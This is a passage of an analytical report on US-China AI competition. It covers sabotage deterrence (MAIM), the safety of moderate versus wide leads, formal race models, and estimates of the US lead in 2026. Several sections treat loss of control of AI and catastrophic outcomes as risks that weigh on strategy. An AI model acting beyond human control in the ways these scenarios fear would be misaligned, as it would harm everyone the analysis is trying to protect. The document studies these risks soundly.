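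In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) observed that a standoff of this kind needs labs secure enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing their models, but not so secure that rival governments can't watch and sabotage them. They thought labs were probably easy to watch and sabotage at the time, because frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Labs have commercial reasons to protect their secrets from everyone, and their governments may insist on it.

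A trailing state that waits for strong evidence before sabotaging a rival's AI project may act too late, while one that acts on weak evidence may attack a project that posed no threat. Mazarr warned that both sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that misreadings could turn the standoff into a hair-trigger balance. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that clearer communication would reduce it. Both could be right, because publicly tying sabotage to particular signs would reduce guesswork but also give governments a justification for acting when they thought they saw one.

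### Sabotage that only buys time

Destroying a data centre does not destroy the knowledge of how to train a model. Wildeford and Delaney noted that developers could rebuild the site or move the work elsewhere, and that cyberattacks alone might not stop them. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, identified a related assumption that other states can detect and interrupt progress at some level, and that doing so would prevent smarter-than-human systems from following. If automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, states would have no time to respond.

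Hendrycks and Khoja answered that, by most projections, that process would take months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. If it were faster, states could choose an earlier red line.

Whether a short delay is worthwhile for the trailing side depends on the harm it risks by sabotaging the leader. Suppose the trailing side values a year under the present balance of power at 0.5 and a year under the leader's domination at 0.1, and counts each year as 90 percent as important as the one before. Delaying domination by one year is then worth 0.04 on average over the whole future, and delaying it by five years is worth about 0.16. If the risk of retaliation reduces the value of sabotage by 0.1, sabotage is worthwhile for a five-year delay but not for a one-year delay.

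Covert sabotage with an expected loss of 0.02 would be worthwhile even if it caused only a one-year delay. It would be worthwhile again the next year if the target remained exposed and the response did not become harsher. The shortness of a delay is therefore a strong argument against missile strikes on data centres, but a much weaker one against tampering with training runs or blocking the supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could disrupt the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years.

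The prospect of a delay may still not deter the leader from trying. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. If sabotage worked four times out of five, a state that kept racing would still have a one-in-five chance of dominance, which it would give up by stopping.

The comparison is too simple if sabotage destroys things the leader could otherwise have kept. A state that stopped short of automated research could still use its data centres for business, medicine and slower kinds of AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly wanted to attach the threat to especially risky methods, so that a rival could turn to safer ones. A rival that pressed on would also have to spend heavily on defences. These losses and expenses might deter a government that wanted AI mainly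 for growth, but they would have less effect on one that believed second place meant ruin.

The sabotage might be too dangerous to attempt. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and argued that a missile strike on an American data centre would probably be a worse provocation. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If the threat of the most severe attacks is not credible, the leading side may tolerate lesser ones and keep developing AI.

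### Whether AI projects should stay vulnerable

Mutual assured destruction relied on each side having weapons that could survive a first strike. Mazarr objected that MAIM reverses this by making a first strike on the other side's AI the normal way to keep order. Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that the two differ, describing MAIM as pre-emption and comparing it to efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. In this report's terms, it is closer to prevention, since the attacker fears what the project will become. Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that objections about identifying an attacker or keeping forces for retaliation do not apply, because MAIM requires neither.

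This reply addresses some of the differences from nuclear deterrence but not Mazarr's worry about first strikes. Striking first gives the attacker no protection if the data centres only train models, because the victim can still hit back with its ordinary cyber units and missiles. But if the data centres run the AI that would conduct the victim's cyberattacks or direct its defences, destroying them could also weaken its response, and AI projects would then resemble the exposed missiles that worried nuclear strategists.

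Mazarr proposed nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that an attack could not succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also wanted to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

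Resilience lowers *F0* by making an attack less useful, but it doesn't raise *F1*. If AI changes the balance of power slowly, lowering *F0* may be enough, because the trailing side has little reason to attack. If the change is fast, a leader with well-protected data centres could pull far ahead, and its rival would have lost the means to stop it. The rival might also see the defences being built and attack before they were finished.

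Mazarr's strategy for addressing this danger is for the United States to invest enough that it never falls decisively behind. If China did the same and succeeded, neither government would face a sudden loss of power. But the export controls Anthropic wants would make it harder for China to keep up.

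## Whether a moderate lead is the safest or the most dangerous position

A moderate lead is the obvious compromise between the dangers of a narrow lead and those of a wide one. It would let the leader pause for some months when it found a problem, but would not let it threaten its rival's survival. The arguments for this compromise are scattered across works that are mostly about other subjects.

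### The case for a moderate lead

Oscar Delaney writes in an essay on deterrence for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that China is unlikely to lose its power while its AI stays nearly as good as America's. China may also expect to catch up quickly after each American advance, especially if it can keep stealing American models. A government that expects this has no need to attack, though Delaney adds that a shortage of chips might leave China uncompetitive even with the same models.

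Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, listed a deliberate balance of AI capabilities among the ways to avoid a preventive war, but they wrote mainly about how the United States could credibly promise not to destroy its rivals' independence. They noted that a rival would find this promise easier to believe if it thought the American advantage was temporary, since the promise would only have to hold until the rival caught up. In Fearon's model, a lead that the trailing side expects to close would not reduce its later payoff from war by much, so it would lose little by waiting.

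The leader would also have to be content with a moderate lead. According to the Washington think tank CSIS's paper *AI and Grand Strategy*, nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, and China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten U.S. survival. If so, the United States can do without a wide lead. A moderate one might also be enough for safety work, which the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued has too small an effect on the race to matter.

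American export policy once aimed at something like a moderate lead. Under a "sliding scale", the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. President Biden's national security adviser dropped that approach in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), saying that the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* criticised the policy that followed, and recommended sustaining American strengths such as software and chip-making equipment while cooperating on AI governance.

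The sliding scale is weak evidence that a moderate lead is stable, because Sullivan did not describe it as a way to reassure anyone. It does show that a government can aim for a moderate lead in chips. Aiming for one in AI would be harder, because it cannot control how much its rival's engineers achieve with their chips.

The compromise also requires a lead that is long enough for safety work but short enough for the rival to tolerate. Suppose safety work takes six months and the trailing side would fear for its survival if the lead exceeded a year. Any lead between six and twelve months would then meet both conditions. But if safety work takes 18 months, no lead would. A lead of one to three years might be decisive. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would fit within a shorter lead, but Amodei's extra year or two might not. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants might therefore be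 too short for the safety work and still long enough to threaten stability.

A moderate lead may also grow or shrink. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into dominance. If so, the trailing side has reason to worry about the leader's research methods as well as the present gap. Theft could shrink the lead. Miles Brundage argued in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated states from stealing their work, so by default other states will not be far behind.

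Fearon's chapter in the same collection raises a different problem for the compromise. Fearon thought that even massive economic and military advantages from AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. If China's leaders agree, they need not fear for their survival even when far behind, so the United States would gain less by limiting its lead.

### A race in which the trailing side can gamble

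Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a study of international races for risky technologies, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe instead assume that either side can cause a disaster that harms both. They found that a gap between the two sides can be more dangerous than a close race.

In their model, two states are learning about a technology that will give a decisive advantage to the first state to use it successfully. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better, if it has one. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster.

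A version of a weapon can be a way of using it as well as a design. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made them more likely to be able to respond in time, but it also made it more likely that someone would start a nuclear war by mistake.

If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version gets the first try. If the versions are equally powerful, chance decides who goes first. A deployment can fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. At the end of each period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches the top level can deploy safely and be sure of winning, unless its rival has got there too. Waiting may lead to a safe victory, but it also gives the rival time to finish first.

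Stafford and colleagues found that the effect of a gap depends on enmity and on how capable the trailing side is. If enmity is moderate or the trailing side is weak, the trailing side does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a close race. If enmity is high and the trailing side is capable, it gambles on a version it does not fully understand, and the shared risk falls when the trailing side catches up.

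They compared this to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level each have a fair chance of winning honestly, so they are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught. A runner who is far behind gives up. But a runner who is only some way behind may see cheating as the only chance left to win.

A calculation shows why the trailing side gambles. Let a side's payoff be 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses (where *e* is the level of enmity) and −1 if there is a disaster. Suppose the trailing side is sure to lose if it waits, but can deploy a version of its AI with an 8 percent chance of winning and a 12 percent chance of causing a disaster.

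If enmity is 0.9, winning is 0.9 better than losing, and a disaster is only 0.1 worse. The gamble has an expected gain of 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 and an expected loss of 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.012, so it is worth taking. If enmity is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.04 and the expected loss is 0.06, so the trailing side waits. It also waits at an enmity of 0.9 if its technology is so weak that it has only a 1 percent chance of winning, because the expected gain is then 0.009, which is less than the expected loss.

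Now suppose the trailing side catches up while enmity is 0.9. It has an even chance of winning if both sides wait, so waiting has an expected loss of 0.45. The same gamble would now have an expected gain of 0.036 and an expected loss of 0.066. But the state can also use its new knowledge to build a safer, equally powerful version, with perhaps an 18 percent chance of winning and a 2 percent chance of disaster. That version is worth deploying, since its expected gain is 0.081 and its expected loss is 0.011. The chance of disaster on each attempt is then a sixth of what it was.

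The table shows the outcomes of a whole race with these illustrative numbers, if each state has a 10 percent chance per period of moving up a level. States at the middle level can also deploy a more powerful version, with a 21 percent chance of winning and a 12 percent chance of disaster, but they do better not to deploy it. Where more than one pattern of behaviour is stable, the table shows results for the safest one.

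| Enmity | Chance of disaster with one side a level ahead | Chance of disaster with both at the middle level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 7.5% |

At the lowest enmity, both sides wait until the technology is safe. At an enmity of 0.25, a side that is ahead still waits because it will probably finish first, but if the sides are level, both deploy early. At 0.5, a side that is ahead also deploys early, so the gap makes little difference. At 0.9, the trailing side starts to gamble and causes most of the disasters.

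These results make it hard to say whether a moderate lead is the safest or the most dangerous position. In an extended version of the model, a large gap was more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity was high and older technology could still win. When either condition was absent, a large gap was the safest. The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether the trailing side can still win.

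A Chinese developer a few months behind would probably be capable enough to gamble, but whether China would want to depends on what it would lose if the United States finished first. People who favour a moderate lead expect it to lose little, because it would soon have similar technology. In the model, this corresponds to low or moderate enmity, where a gap is no more dangerous than a close race. But the model assumes that the first successful user gains a decisive advantage, even over a close rival. If that is true of AI, keeping the lead moderate would not reduce what China would lose by finishing second, and it would keep a capable rival in the race.

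The model's limits could change this conclusion. Neither state can learn faster by working harder, and neither can attack. Enmity is always less than 1, so even a desperate state prefers defeat to a shared disaster. A government that thought defeat was as bad as disaster, and was otherwise sure to lose, would gamble on any chance of winning, even from far behind. However, real officials may be more cautious than the model predicts, though in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often.

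Safety research can also raise the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 0.5, and researchers reduce the chance of disaster in the first example from 12 percent to 5 percent, which raises the chance of winning from 8 percent to 15 percent. The trailing side would not have deployed the old version, but it deploys the improved one because the expected gain of 0.075 exceeds the expected loss of 0.025. The research therefore raises the risk of disaster from zero to 5 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is a problem for any plan in which the leader uses its lead to make the technology a little safer and then shares what it has learned.

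### A gap that helps rivals make a deal

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) gives a formal argument in favor of a moderate gap. In its model, the trailing side can agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both sides keep the agreement out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. If being first brings large rewards, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is moderate.

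A likely reason is that a leader who is barely ahead has little to offer, while one who is far ahead has little need to bargain for its rival's restraint. The United States might offer, for example, medical or scientific discoveries made with AI in return for limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI research. Each side would need a way to tell whether the other was keeping its word.

The same gap could therefore make a deal possible and, if the deal failed, leave a capable trailing side with a reason to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that other countries might reduce the danger by helping the trailing side catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that its rival gives up. But Stafford and colleagues thought it might be better to reduce enmity, for example by creating institutions that build trust. Helping the leader get far ahead would also increase the risk of a preventive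 attack, a risk their model leaves out.

### Combining the risk of disaster with the risk of attack

Rendall and colleagues argued that an analysis of AI competition is badly incomplete if it ignores the risk of losing control of AI. They considered that danger alongside two older ones, war and being overtaken by a rival. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also combines several dangers, in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. The paper then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. Finally, it adds risks such as the misuse of AI.

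A much simpler example shows how the risks of disaster and attack trade off. The numbers are illustrative, and the chances of attack in particular are not estimates. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster at maximum enmity is 50 percent with a moderate lead of 0.5 and 20 percent with a wide lead of 0.8. Suppose the chance of attack at the moderate lead is 5 percent, and that an attack ends the race and is as bad as an AI disaster.

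The total risk at the moderate lead is then 5 percent plus half of the remaining 95 percent, or 52.5 percent. At the wide lead, it is *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of attack. The two are equal when *q* is about 41 percent, so the wide lead is worse only if it makes an attack more than eight times as likely as the moderate lead does.

This threshold changes a great deal with how bad an attack would be. If an attack is *v* times as bad as an AI disaster, the wide lead is worse when

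*q* > (0.275 + 0.05*v*) / (*v* − 0.2)

provided *v* is more than 0.2. The table gives some examples.

| Harm from an attack compared with an AI disaster | Chance of attack above which the wide lead is worse |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | Never |
| Three-quarters as bad | 57% |
| Equally bad | 41% |
| Twice as bad | 21% |
| Five times as bad | 11% |
| Ten times as bad | 8% |

An attack could mean anything from a cyberattack that ruins a training run to a nuclear war. The upper rows suit someone who thinks an AI disaster would kill everybody while a nuclear war would leave many survivors, and the lower rows might suit someone who expects an AI disaster to be damaging but recoverable. Delaney wrote that reasonable people can disagree greatly about how bad a nuclear war would be.

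Delaney's rough probabilities, published by IAPS, also help estimate *q*. Delaney gave about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and about a 60 percent chance that China would respond with sabotage if it does expect this. Together these imply about a 42 percent chance of sabotage, almost exactly the threshold for an attack as bad as a disaster.

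But Delaney's 42 percent covers any sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and Delaney thought cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes. The sabotage would therefore probably do far less harm than an AI disaster. On these numbers, the wide lead looks better than the moderate one, unless limited sabotage is likely to grow into a major war. Other estimates could reverse this result. Patell and Guest noted that writers on preventive conflict differ dramatically about how likely it is.

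The result also depends on the disaster risks. If luck affects who wins the race, as described earlier for the Armstrong model, the disaster risk is about 44 percent at the moderate lead and 36 percent at the wide one. The threshold for an equally bad attack falls from 41 percent to 18 percent, because the wide lead then prevents fewer disasters.

The threshold would be higher if the trailing side were more reckless at a moderate lead than at a wide one. Suppose it has a separate 20 percent chance of causing a disaster at the moderate lead, where it still hopes to win, but only a 5 percent chance at the wide lead, where it has mostly given up. Without luck, and with the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold rises from 41 percent to 50 percent. If the trailing side were just as reckless at the wide lead, this extra argument for a wide lead would disappear.

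Enmity makes the largest difference. At an enmity of 0.5, the Armstrong formula allows complete safety at a lead of 0.5, so widening the lead to 0.8 prevents no disasters and is worse if it raises the chance of attack above 5 percent. A narrow lead of 0.2 would still carry a 60 percent risk of disaster, so a moderate lead would be the safest of the three unless it made an attack very likely. In the example based on *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable trailing side also declines to gamble at an enmity of 0.5. At an enmity of 0.9 it gambles, and the Armstrong formula no longer allows complete safety at a lead of 0.5. A moderate lead is therefore safest between rivals who could tolerate losing, but it offers much less protection when enmity is high.

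## The view that the race matters more than the size of the lead

A moderate lead gives little protection when each side would take almost any risk to avoid losing. Some writers conclude that no lead, however large, would make a race to superintelligence safe. They think that the prize makes both sides hurry, and that an AI beyond human control would harm the winner as well as the loser.

### Why a lead may not make racing safe

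*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the two beliefs that lead people to favour a race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, even for the state that is ahead. These beliefs are that the first to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that a state's rivals know this.

A rival that understood the stakes might attack before the leader finished its project. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. The leader could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman thought that the large amounts of chips and electricity it required would be very hard to conceal.

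They also thought the same conditions were likely to produce both a decisive advantage and a loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and roughly keep up. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires very rapid progress, which gives researchers little time to learn how to control each new system. Losing control would also be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces.

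Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup easier. Rendall and colleagues made a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead", warning that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the best human experts at every kind of mental work. The usual case for a wide lead assumes that the leader will use the extra time to work on alignment. But even if engineers solved alignment, preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a gradual handover of power to machines would remain possible. Reducing those risks takes laws, treaties and new institutions, which are slow to build.

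Racing may also make alignment research less useful. Testing a model for dangerous abilities helps only if the developer can stop after finding them. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

Whether two states can avoid a race depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so a state should hold back if *p* is above 1/9. With payoffs like these, even unreliable inspections could prevent a race.

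Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used less favourable numbers. Mutual restraint and racing alone are each worth 3 to a state, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. A state then does better to race if there is any chance that its rival will. They meant only the order of the payoffs to matter, and they thought cooperation would bring further benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state should hold back when *p*, the probability that its rival holds back, is above 50 percent. The argument against racing is therefore much stronger if mutual restraint is clearly better than racing alone.

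Katzke and Futerman accepted that a state might race while fully aware of the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that stopping carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it instead. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. An agreement would change this choice if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent.

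### When a state would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose to race or pause. Pausing is completely safe. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability, but if that state wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. The choice depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead, on the same scale as the 0.15 gained by racing.
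- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when losing costs nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is how bad a disaster would be. A safe win is worth 1, a total defeat is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −*C*.
- Technological uncertainty is described as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations one side always wins, so it works as a measure of how much luck affects the result.

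In the Armstrong model, a disaster is never worse than total defeat, but here it can be many times worse, which gives a state a selfish reason to pause.

Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises to 82 percent, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). If *C* is above about 1.6, this is less than 0.5, so each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

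Pausing alone is much harder to justify. The rival would probably win, so one state's pause would cut the overall risk of disaster only from 15 to 12 percent. Such a pause would make sense only if *C* were above about 8.9.

The table shows what happens at other gaps, with the same values for *W* and uncertainty.

| Capability gap | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause if they trust each other |
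| 0.1 | Both race | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 0.2 | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
| 0.5 | Only the leader pauses | Only the leader pauses | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |

A gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the trailing side less willing. At a gap of 0.2, the leader will pause whatever its rival does if *C* is above about 1.4. The trailing side will join the pause only if *C* is above about 3.6, because its chance of winning is only 12 percent if both pause, compared with 38 percent if it races while the leader pauses.

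The size of the lead matters in this model. At a *C* of 2, a gap of 0.1 would end a pause that evenly matched rivals might have kept, while a gap of 0.2 would let the leader pause alone. But the size matters much less once both governments fear a disaster enough. If *C* is above about 4.2, the trailing side will join a paused leader at any gap.

A smaller prize also makes it easier for rivals to agree to pause. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched rivals can do so when *C* is only 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

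Roussel and colleagues thought governments were coming to see uncontrolled AI as more dangerous. They cited experts' warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This is evidence of concern, but it is little evidence that governments fear a disaster several times more than defeat. Trump's insistence on winning suggests that his government does not.

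### A race that a worse disaster does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model the race is already under way, and each state has to decide whether to deploy its AI or let its rival go first. Deploying costs *I*. The AI works with probability *π* and produces a prize of *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. If it fails, both sides suffer a loss of *D*. The payoffs are

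Going first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Going second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out. A state prefers to go first when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

and *D* has no effect on this threshold.

For example, suppose deploying costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of working and the loser gets nothing. Each state then wants to go first once the prize exceeds 12.5. If a disaster would cost 100, deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 37.5. If the prize is between those two figures, a state expects to lose by deploying but does it anyway, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster would cost 1,000, the range extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

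The two models differ on whether a state can make a disaster less likely by holding back. Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy a system that is just as dangerous, so waiting makes nobody safer. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses will build a safe AI if it wins. In their model, when the rivals are evenly matched, one state's pause lowers the risk of disaster by 12 percentage points if the other is also pausing, but by less than 3 points if the other is racing. The case with a racing rival is close to Tan's, which is why it takes such a high *C* to make a state pause alone.

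A state may also believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's. In that case, deploying first seems to reduce the risk, and the worse the potential disaster, the more eager the state is to deploy. Tan thinks this belief helps explain why some AI companies that warn about the danger are also racing.

Tan's assumption fits the last days of a close race, when each side knows that the other is ready. It fits less well when the trailing side is many months from finishing, or before either side has committed to a race. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

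In this model, sharing the prize works better than warning people about the disaster. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm and the loser were guaranteed 40 percent of the prize, neither state would rush to deploy until the prize reached 62.5 units, at which point deployment would also be worthwhile for the two states together. With equal shares, neither state would have any reason to go first.

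### How much of the haste comes from competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of the prize. The model has three competing companies and covers the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A shared rule limiting the computing power they use to make AI more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

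The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while the 69 months and the 6 percent are results of Gan's model. Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, and fitted the strength of the competition so that they would choose that share. Gan fitted the benefit of safety research to the scenario's estimate that a stricter safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent. Because the model starts from these assumptions, it can't predict how fast companies will race, but it does estimate how much a common rule would slow them if the scenario were right.

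The companies race because each controls only a third of the total danger and slowing down lowers its chance of winning the prize. If speed had no effect on who won, they would take 55 months and the risk would be 12 percent. By this comparison, competition for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the extra risk from racing.

That figure depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes each company count the full danger from its own research, competition accounts for only 39 percent of the extra risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the two figures become 69 and 20 percent. The prize matters in every case, but the model does not establish that it is always the main cause.

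The common rule also nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 percent of computing power. If governments would accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best rule would still leave a 47 percent risk.

If only one of the three companies cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow down only a little, and the risk would fall from 75 percent to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

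Gan modelled identical firms and left out leads that rivals can observe, so the results do not show whether a wider lead would make a company more careful. They also apply only loosely to the United States and China, because nobody can impose rules on two great powers the way a government can on companies, and because a state that falls behind, unlike a company, could attack its rival with military force.

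### Why the lead may still matter

People who favour a wide lead can answer that the United States may have no way to stop China from racing, in which case the size of the US lead determines whether the United States can safely slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes the other side more likely to join in. They took no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to.

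They also accepted that a decisive advantage might require being many steps ahead. If so, a leader could lose part of its lead, or even fall slightly behind, without coming under its rival's control. This would make a pause less risky for the leader but also weaken the case for racing.

In both models of states, the lead affects whether states hold back. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, widening the gap from 0 to 0.2 lowers the value of *C* at which the leader will pause alone, from 8.9 to 1.4. Tan thought that if reliable monitoring showed a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could stop worrying about being overtaken and return to weighing the prize against the disaster. But the trailing side might then deploy an unsafe system once it saw the leader was about to finish.

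If only the leader pauses, the overall risk of disaster is about 6 percent at a gap of 0.2. At a gap of 0.5 it is below 1 percent, because the trailing side almost never wins. The harder problem for this reply is that the model, like Armstrong's, counts only the risk from the winner's AI, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on. If the loser later ran its own AI with the same 15 percent risk, a wide lead would postpone the danger without reducing it.

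An American AI that could shut down every dangerous project abroad would remove that danger, but it would also give the United States the kind of decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman think a rival might go to war to prevent.

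## How large the US lead is, and how large each side believes it to be

Most estimates from late 2026 put the American lead over China at three to nine months. The higher figures would cover the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thought a leader might need, but even nine months is less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. The estimates differ partly because people measure different things, and most are based on models that the public can use.

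### Estimates from three months to nine

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which developers keep on their own machines and sell access to. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index designed for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Raschka put the gap at about three months.

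A figure like this changes daily. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the model on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. It was 52 days behind on that date.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

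Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the model did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had fewer tests of this second type and treated them as weaker evidence, but Chinese models may be further behind on long, independent work than on single tasks.

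Other estimates are judgements about the two countries as a whole. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in October that the American lead was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November, and added that the United States had roughly seven times as much computing power as China. Neither explained how he estimated the number of months.

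| Source | Date | Lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months | Best open-weight model and best public closed models, general benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months | Best open-weight and closed models, general benchmarks |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cybersecurity |
| Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Best open-weight model and closed models, cybersecurity |
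| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | October 2026 | About 6 months | The two countries |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | The two countries' leading labs |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the gap look smaller than it is if open-model developers do this more than closed-model developers.

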